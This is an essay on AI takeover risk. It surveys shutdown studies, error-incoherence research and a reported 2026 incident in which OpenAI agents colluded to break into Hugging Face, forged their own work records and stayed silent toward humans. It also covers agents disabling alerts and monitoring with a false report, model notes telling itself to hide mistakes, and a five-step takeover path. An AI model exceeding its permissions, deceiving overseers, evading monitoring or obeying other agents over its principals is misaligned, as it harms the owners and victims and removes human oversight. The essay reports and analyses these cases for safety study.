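A commenter beneath the post objected that Google DeepMind had explained away the behavior people should worry about. The commenter argued that the models had worked out that being shut down would stop them from finishing a task, and that some had acted on this, as instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction can outweigh that reasoning in one case, the commenter added, but developers can't write an instruction for every unwanted step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that reasoning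 about a task someone has just assigned differs from a general tendency to stay in operation, and that only the first was needed to explain the results.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Google DeepMind's evidence against an innate survival drive is strong in this experiment, but Bostrom's argument never relied on such a drive. The kind of system he describes would also have complied after finishing its task, if finishing was its only goal. It is more reassuring that the models followed a clear order before the task was finished, because this shows that they gave the order more weight than the task.

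### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal or incoherence

The theory of takeover assumes that a dangerous system steers towards the same wrong outcome again and again. Many AI failures look more like confusion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. If an agent should pay a supplier £100 but pays £103 every time, its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. If it instead pays £97 half the time and £103 the other half, the average squared error is still 9, but the average payment is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case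 and 1 in the second.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between attempts. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed wish to keep running.

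Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

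Hägele and colleagues expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, a rebellion is less likely, because agents that can't stick to a plan will struggle to carry out a joint one. Developers can reduce variance by combining several attempts, although this works better for exam questions than for agents whose actions can't be undone.

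There are several reasons not to rely too much on this result. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall, so a rise doesn't mean that a model is getting worse. For example, if bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Bias also isn't the same as a goal, since a student who always gives the same wrong date for a battle isn't pursuing anything. And an agent that attacked its owner in one run out of 20 would look incoherent by this measure but would still be extremely dangerous.

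The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues do not think the developers' rewards were badly wrong for them. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve, because better training would bring the models closer to the wrong target. Russell and Karnofsky worry about that situation, which this study barely tests.

### An experiment that would divide the views

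Researchers still need a test that looks for the same aim in many different settings. If they suspected that a model tries to protect its current values, as the choices in *Utility Engineering* might suggest, they could run it as an agent in several dozen unrelated jobs, such as bookkeeping, travel booking and software repair. In a randomly chosen half of the runs, a small action would make retraining less likely but slightly harm the work. In the other half, the same action would protect something unimportant, such as the colour of a website. If the model took the action more often when it made retraining less likely, and did so in most of the jobs, a dramatic story or an awkward task could not easily explain the difference.

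The researchers would then vary the instructions. In some runs they would not mention retraining, in others they would tell the agent to allow it, and in others they would state clearly that allowing it mattered more than the job. An aim that disappeared once the instructions were clear would be much less worrying than one that persisted. If it persisted, the agent would be rejecting an order it had understood, which is the third mark of a rebellion.

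A negative result would mean little unless the test could detect a real aim. The researchers could check this by fine-tuning a second model to protect its values and seeing whether the test detected that aim. This would also help address a question the shutdown studies left open. The competing goal in those studies came from the instructions, so they didn't test whether a clear order would work as well against a goal that came from training.

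Gupta and colleagues argue that counting a model's actions can support a claim about how it behaves, but supporting a claim about the cause requires changing something inside the model. If weakening one pattern of internal activity reduced the protective actions in bookkeeping, travel booking and software repair alike, it would be much more plausible that a single aim caused them all.

If no aim persisted, the result would support Fernandez Macias, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that current models are too weak. GPT-5 and Grok 4, among the newest models in the shutdown trials, came out in 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Researchers would need to repeat the test on each new generation of models, partly because training on longer tasks could make models behave more consistently than the ones Hägele and colleagues studied.

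The test should also randomly vary how realistic the jobs look, which Anthropic did not do when it compared blackmail rates. If models took protective actions more often when the jobs looked more like real work, good behaviour in an obviously artificial test would be very weak evidence of safety.

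## What the AI agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to do

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and this detailed record is the best evidence so far about the motives of AI agents outside experiments designed to tempt them. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, and three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, published another the same day. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

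### How a hacking test became an attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a message asking other agents for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

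The agent was probably right about its task. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which they did not intend. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were therefore more than 40 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the other 700.

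The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had wrongly concluded from the research paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they got it. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but they don't seem to have learned anything that helped them fool the scorer. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One agent concluded that the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its access no longer worked. Agents that were determined to keep what they had taken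 would probably have reacted more strongly.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
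| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both accounts could be right, because most agents gave both reasons. The difference matters because stolen solutions help an agent cheat on only one test, while learning how to fool the scorer could help it cheat on later tests too.

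The agents knew they had gone beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the test program, not Hugging Face. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They often had no clear idea how the attack would help. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators hoped to find something new in old records and "help broader ecosystem".

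The agents showed little sign of trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out, with some caution, what it could do.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries they successfully faked. The fakes investigators found were small, obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents almost always discussed fooling the automated scorer or getting past automated security checks, and very rarely deceiving people. This makes them less like conspirators, although the same techniques could also mislead a human investigator.

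These findings call for caution because nobody carefully checked the labels in the table, which were assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period up to 13 July, although it says its agents compromised more of its own systems after that.

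Written reasoning may also leave things out. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI has said it would probably fail to notice if its later model GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose. The July transcripts are still fairly convincing evidence of the agents' motives, because the agents wrote so openly about cheating that it is hard to see what they would have gained by hiding a different aim.

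### How training and scoring encouraged it

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the test's scoring. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and cheating works with probability p. An honest agent with an impossible task gets 0, and one that cheats gets p on average, so cheating pays however unlikely it is to work. If getting caught cost 9 marks, the average would be

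p − 9(1 − p),

and cheating would pay only if it worked more than 90% of the time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the July test measured the agents but did not train them. They must already have had the habit. OpenAI's report supports this. In one earlier training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI also found that agents probed the systems around them increasingly often over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply.

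OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks they generalised this to working with agents through channels nobody had provided. This is a plausible case of goal misgeneralisation, because "cooperate with other agents" and "cooperate with the agents your developer has connected you to" would fit most of the training equally well.

### Sacrifices, vetoes and silence

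Some agents gave up their own runs, which suggests they did not care only about their own scores. Certain experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its task or ended its run early, so organisers recruited volunteers, usually agents with little of their budget left.

One recruit promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had already ruined its own chances and that the results could save hundreds of others. The recruit wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness favoured going ahead, and it apparently decided to keep its promise. A different agent agreed despite having a very large budget left, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

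These agents thought they had little to lose, which makes the sacrifice less impressive. The agent that first suggested one of these experiments prepared to take part itself, then calculated that the risk to its own task was too high and removed its preparations minutes before handing in its work. But other agents helped the group when they expected nothing in return, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that tried to benefit from the group without contributing.

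Some agents treated the group as an authority. One, a volunteer, wrote, "We should obey collective." Another noticed that nothing on the message board forbade it to use login details it had found, and concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. This was obedience of a sort, but OpenAI was no longer giving the orders. It may be the most worrying behavior in the transcripts, because an agent that takes instructions from whichever group it joins could end up working against its owner without having any deep aim of its own.

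Refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. At most about 50 didn't, and some of those may have been busy with other work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using the access it had stolen.

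In a stranger case, an agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email because it could amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found Hugging Face login details and opened the way into the company's servers. Objecting to a polite email but not to a break-in looks more like the result of habits left over from training than part of a plan.

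No agent told a human what was happening. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed login details, and another noted that there was no user to tell.

### The notes about not being subservient

In September, OpenAI started publishing reports of misaligned behaviour by its models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six.

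During training, an unreleased version of Astra left notes on 27 occasions telling itself to ignore its normal constraints in later work. In one, it wrote that it did not answer to corporations or governments, and added, "You view your relationship to the user as one of equals." Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, called the behavior relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern.

Taken literally, the notes are a clearer rejection of human authority than anything the July agents wrote. They contain no mention of a test or a score, and they have no obvious use in completing a task. This makes them better evidence of a goal nobody assigned than the Hugging Face attack is, if they reflect a goal at all.

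One note begins by telling the model that it is free from the roles that "bind other chatbots". This sounds a lot like the instructions people post online to persuade chatbots to drop their rules, and the model may have been reproducing them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that such text can affect a model. It trained fairly small language models from scratch, changing only the training material about AI systems. Text about AI, much of which shows it behaving badly, made the models more misaligned when they acted as an AI assistant.

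Where the notes came from matters less than whether the model behaved differently after reading them, and Forlini reports no refusal or attack afterward. If the notes didn't affect its later work, they were closer to fiction than to a goal.

The behaviour in the second report has a more obvious practical purpose. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found many notes in which the model told itself to hide mistakes or bad behaviour from the person overseeing it. One read, "Be transparent only if asked." A model that gets better scores when nobody notices its mistakes could easily learn to do this. Unlike in the Hugging Face transcripts, the target of the deception was a human overseer.

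The other four reports describe a model that made up earnings figures for a county in California, a model that created a false source for an answer it had worked out itself, and two groups of agents that shared information through channels they weren't supposed to use. In all four cases, the behaviour helped with the task or made it look successful. OpenAI chooses what to publish, so the six cases don't show how common each kind of behaviour is.

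### Trouble during ordinary tasks

Impossible hacking tasks don't explain all the trouble, because some agents with ordinary work caused it too. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports on findings from Transluce, a laboratory that studies how AI systems behave. In May and June, agents tried to get past security controls while looking for a photograph in a university library, American education data and Australian statistics on medicines. Nobody had told them to attack anything, and they seem to have started when ordinary requests failed.

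Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal and opened both public and private files. The portal held no individual medical records. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to work out who had written a blog post. It got past its network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused work on its most advanced models.

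The agent's aim was trivial, as it was in the case involving the photograph. These cases suggest that the agents had learned to treat obstacles as things to get around, whatever the task. An agent can have this habit without a secret aim, but fixing a faulty hacking test doesn't remove it.

Transluce has also reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian and an American government website. It was not confident enough to attribute the attempts to OpenAI, according to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026).

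Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. After the July attack, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and initially found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Sharma (2026) explains in *From chatbots to hackers* that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Those that believed this did not knowingly go beyond their instructions.

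In two later cases, both in October, OpenAI agents weakened human oversight. One turned off automatic alerts to the company's staff. A few days later, another removed a monitoring system and told staff that it had done the opposite. the-geek.ru's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, which relays a Financial Times report, says that both agents considered keeping the safeguards but then took standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. A misunderstanding could explain why they weakened the safeguards, but not why one gave staff a false report. That agent may have been hiding what it did, or it may have described its work wrongly, as AI models often do.

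### The incidents and the four marks of rebellion

None of these cases clearly has all four marks of a rebellion.

| Case | Aim nobody assigned | Awareness of an authority | Rejection of that authority | Joint action against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Partly: fooling the scorer and helping other agents | Yes | Yes, of the limits on the task | Partly: joint action to defeat the test |
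| Notes about subservience | Possibly | Yes | In words | No |
| Notes about hiding mistakes | Possibly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Searches for public information | No | Unclear | Unclear | Not clearly |
| Anthropic's three incidents | No | Unclear | No, if the models believed the simulation | No sign of it |
| Weakened monitoring in October | No | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it |

The Hugging Face attack comes closest to a rebellion. Its agents understood a limit, ignored it and worked together on a huge scale. But they were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which would be an odd goal if they had rejected OpenAI's authority. The subservience notes express the defiance that the attack lacked, but they involved no joint action and had no known result.

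The incidents in the table involved different models, so together they don't show that a rebellion has begun. They do show that AI agents have already acted jointly, which many people expected to be the hardest part of a rebellion.

### How far this is from a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal essay that week that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. Earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking at an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked on long projects that outlasted individual agents, and they tried to hide what they had done.

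Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. On 30 August, she added an explanation that makes a narrower prediction. She expects that agents will probably be able, within six months, to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its permission. She thinks a takeover could plausibly follow in these steps:

1. Agents set up a hidden deployment in the company that built them.
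2. They weaken the systems that should find and remove it.
3. They bring in newer and more capable models, and try to make those models serve the group.
4. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of later systems.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which lets the group seize power by force.

Cotra's 50% is a judgement about how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability. It is hard to interpret because the second half may be much harder than the first. Every step on her list requires a lasting aim that would give the agents a reason to hide for months. The July agents had shown scale, cooperation and skill, but no such aim. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but she thinks they easily could have done so if they had been focused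 on fooling people rather than the scorer.

On the opposite reading, the agents were carrying out a badly designed task. The problems were impossible, cheating carried no extra penalty, and the agents' training had rewarded persistence. OpenAI adds that the agents lacked the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, its standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the agents were determined to pursue an aim, their behavior should not depend so much on their setting.

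This explanation accounts very well for how the attack began, but less well for the agents that knew they were going beyond the task, or for those that gave up their own chance of passing. Even OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, rather than as obedience.

The two readings are also more compatible than they look. If agents care only about passing tests, controlling the scorer would help them pass, and controlling the company that runs it would help even more. Instrumental convergence could therefore lead them down the path Cotra describes. But agents whose aim ends with the test would have no reason to continue afterwards. The strongest reason to doubt Cotra's estimate is that nobody has shown that the July agents wanted anything after the test ended. But companies are training agents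 on longer and longer tasks, so an aim that ends with the task would last longer, and this is the strongest reason to take the estimate seriously.

### Whether many AI systems would act as one side

A takeover by many systems requires them to support one another when it matters. The July attack is alarming evidence that they can. Agents that had never communicated before invented rules for sharing files, dividing work and vetoing risky actions. An agent with little of its budget left passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time. After 13 July, another set of agents found the message board and adopted a method the first set had invented for proving who had written a message.

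Shared training made cooperation much easier. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and they often understood messages that were almost meaningless to human readers. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so cooperation wasn't limited to copies of one model, although both models came from OpenAI. Amodei's warning that the same fault could appear in many systems at once seems well founded.

It also weakens the hope that some agents would report the others. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the probability that none would do so is

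0.99^1,200 ≈ 0.000006,

or about 1 in 170,000. Since none did, either the chance was far below 1% or the agents' choices were not independent. Both are bad news for anyone who plans to have copies of a model watch one another. On the other hand, OpenAI had given them no obvious way to report anything, and an agent might use a reporting button if it had one.

But the July agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They were all taking the same test, they all believed the same scorer was grading them, and one agent passing didn't make it harder for another to pass. Agents with opposed tasks would have less reason to cooperate. For example, a bank's fraud detector and a thief's hacking agent can't both succeed, even if they run on the same model.

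The group also quarrelled. Agents overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to wait and worried about impostors. One asked for objections to a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for replies and then went ahead. These are ordinary problems for a new organisation, and more capable agents might solve them, but they suggest that the 1,200 agents were not acting as a single mind.

Systems from rival developers would have different training and owners. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so OpenAI's agents are not the only ones that communicate with each other. But this doesn't show that a Claude agent would risk its task to help an OpenAI agent. On present evidence, copies and close relatives of one model may well act together when they have the same goal, but AI systems as a whole are no more likely than humans to form a single side.

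### What would separate the readings

Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of the July setting by giving every agent a task it can solve, or by scoring agents higher for admitting failure than for getting caught. If the cooperation and cheating almost vanished, the badly set task would explain most of what happened. Researchers could also keep July's conditions but give the agents a simple way to alert a person. If the agents used it, that would show that their silence had come mostly from having nobody to tell.

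To test loyalty between agents, researchers could let only a few of them pass, give some of them opposed tasks, or mix in models from other companies. If an agent still gave up its own run for an unfamiliar agent, it would be much harder to explain that behavior as a bad test-taking habit. To test the effect of the subservience notes, researchers could insert the same text into some runs and not others, then check whether the model was more likely to ignore a clear instruction when the text was present.

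The most useful experiment would be to tell the agents, truthfully and in a way they could verify, that they had all passed. If they were only trying to pass the test, they should then stop. If they kept collecting access, hiding their records and recruiting newer agents, Cotra's first step would look much closer. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run new trials on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and says even its own researchers can't use it, so the experiment would need a different model.

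## How to prepare if AI systems may turn against people

People who expect unintended goals to lead to conflict don't want to wait for an experiment showing what AI agents do after passing their tests. Most of them put prevention first because they think that by the time people needed a plan for fighting a superintelligent system, it would probably be too late for one to work.

### Why a plan to fight comes second

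An ordinary chess player can't predict how the best chess program will beat her, but she can be almost certain that it will. If she could predict its moves, she could play as well as it does. Yudkowsky has long used this comparison, which applies to any plan for a war with a superintelligent system because the planners would have to foresee the moves of an opponent that plans better than they do.

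A hostile AI system would also choose when to attack. As Carlsmith noted, it could behave well until defiance was worth the risk, so an open attack might mean that it already expected to win.

Emergency plans could still help against weaker systems. At some stage, AI systems may be able to do enormous damage without being able to defeat everyone, and some may act too early or hide badly, as the agents in July did. The value of a plan depends on how long that stage lasts. If it lasts for decades, people may face many emergencies. If AI systems pass through it in a few months because they are helping to build their successors, people may never get the chance to use the plan.

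Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems contract rights. This is also prevention, since it is meant to remove the motive for an attack. Most pessimists would rather make sure nobody builds a system that could attack.

### A halt or a slower pace

Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. Governments would gather the most advanced chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would make it illegal to keep more than a handful of those chips anywhere else, or to publish research that made powerful AI easier to build. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, the others should be prepared to destroy it.

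*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks for much less. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They say the world may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

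In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first measure.

These proposals differ partly because their supporters disagree about what extra time would achieve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as an "operational excellence theory of alignment", in which AI turns out well if everyone does their job. He complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, a few extra months could be very valuable, because careful engineers could fix faults they already know how to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the right goals, so a few months would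 only delay the disaster.

The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose also has to work much better than a slowdown. If some companies cheat on a slowdown, the rest of the industry still gains time. But if a single superintelligent system would be fatal, a halt fails as soon as someone builds one in secret. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want such intrusive enforcement, which makes it hard to imagine governments agreeing to their plan.

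### What has come of these proposals

By December 2026, no such treaty existed. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu both rejected a slowdown in October. Guthrie said a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would not necessarily overtake the United States if American AI development slowed, contrary to the usual assumption. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn so closely from American models' outputs, published research and proven techniques. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it,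 so the gap might hardly change.

Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than people expect, because each step forward takes several times more computing power than the last. If each new generation of models needs ten times as much as the one before, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by about 0.3 of a generation (log₁₀ 2).

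This is a good answer to Guthrie if the estimates are roughly right, though nobody can observe how fast Chinese companies would progress on their own. It doesn't address the worry of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect people to lose control whichever country is ahead.

The employees' letter has had more effect on companies than on the law. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity improved over time and suggested using this to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Companies could agree to limit how far perplexity falls in a year.

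A perplexity limit would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, provided that every company measured perplexity on the same text. But OpenAI's figures concern pre-training, while the habits behind the July attack seem to have come largely from later training on tasks. A company could keep to the limit and still train the same model into a much more capable agent.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei says that no safety incident caused the delay, that smaller internal research continues, and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied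 with progress on security by January.

Six weeks is a small result after months of calls for a slower pace, but it is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. An extension would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down, because by then it would be further behind any rival that had carried on.

The second essay also proposes five principles for federal law:

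1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations test models, and a regulator can block the release of one that is too dangerous.
3. Outside evaluators have the same access inside a company as its employees.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI.
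5. The law provides a way to pace progress across the industry.

A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligent system could become.

None of this is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that many voters cared about AI, but it isn't yet clear what Congress will do. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, may come close to part of Amodei's programme. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reportedly adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

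### RAND's rehearsal for a robot insurgency

If prevention fails, governments will have to respond to a kind of attack they have never faced. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) rehearsed such a response at RAND, an American policy research organisation, through an exercise called Robot Insurgency. They ran it four times from spring 2025, each time with 11 to 14 people playing the president's senior national security advisers.

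In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what their goals are.

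The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

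A government can't easily prepare to fight China and ask for its help at the same time. Blaming China in the first turn would therefore make the players' best response in the second turn much harder. An AI system that understood this would have a reason to leave false evidence against another country. In the exercise, an official briefing settles who was to blame after a week, but real investigators might take much longer or get it wrong.

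The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also found that they lacked:

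- a list of the infrastructure to unplug first
- a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles without shutting down all of them
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, since most of these people work for private companies
- backups for systems such as finance, food and health care
- an established private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

One group realised that the agents would probably have compromised the communications network needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

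Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be "nearly impossible". This is weak evidence about real AI systems, because the scenario assumed the agents had already spread through much of the world's infrastructure. The players were also mostly analysts. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 had just one. The finding that lists, backups and communications were missing is more useful, because officials can check whether they exist without deciding how likely the scenario is.

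### Deciding when an emergency has begun

RAND's players knew from the start that they had an emergency. In a real incident, someone would first have to decide whether a strange result in a company's computer logs is serious enough to call a minister. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold for that decision. Governments and companies don't agree on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are.

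The report recommends an agreed definition and agreed criteria for detection, and says companies should write procedures for escalating a problem and practise them regularly. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. OpenAI had several warnings before July and restarted its test anyway. A rule to stop all work after a particular kind of alert until an outsider had reviewed it might have helped more than a better detector.

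Quick detection matters because Somani and colleagues expect containment to fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They consider firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security measures essential but possibly insufficient.

### Last resorts against a rogue AI

RAND has also studied what governments could do if an AI system had copied itself around the world and ordinary containment had failed. In a November 2025 paper, Michael Vermeer, who helped design the Robot Insurgency exercise, considered three options: a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. He concluded that none was likely to be both practical and effective, and that they could do immense damage.

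A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. It would cut power to hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, but copies of the AI outside the area or on protected computers would keep running. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

Shutting down the internet would require the cooperation of a huge number of networks in countries that may not trust one another, and their engineers would normally use the internet to coordinate. A shutdown might stop copies of an AI from communicating, but it wouldn't delete them, and people would eventually need to reconnect.

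Using specialised AI to fight a rogue AI would do less immediate damage. But if the specialised AI were capable enough to win, people would have to trust its goals, and the emergency would have given them good reason to doubt that they knew how to give an AI the right ones. These problems strengthen the case for prevention, even for people who think a rogue AI is unlikely, because there is no good fallback once one has spread widely.

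### Giving AI systems less to work with

Companies can also reduce the damage in advance by limiting what their AI systems can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, set out a three-part scheme for doing this that doesn't require anyone to know a system's goals.

- **Deployment context** is the job a system does and the place where it does it. A mistake in a power station matters more than one in a film recommendation, and failures can spread between connected systems.
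- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as an email account or a connection to a bank.
- **Permissions** are what the system has authority to do with them.

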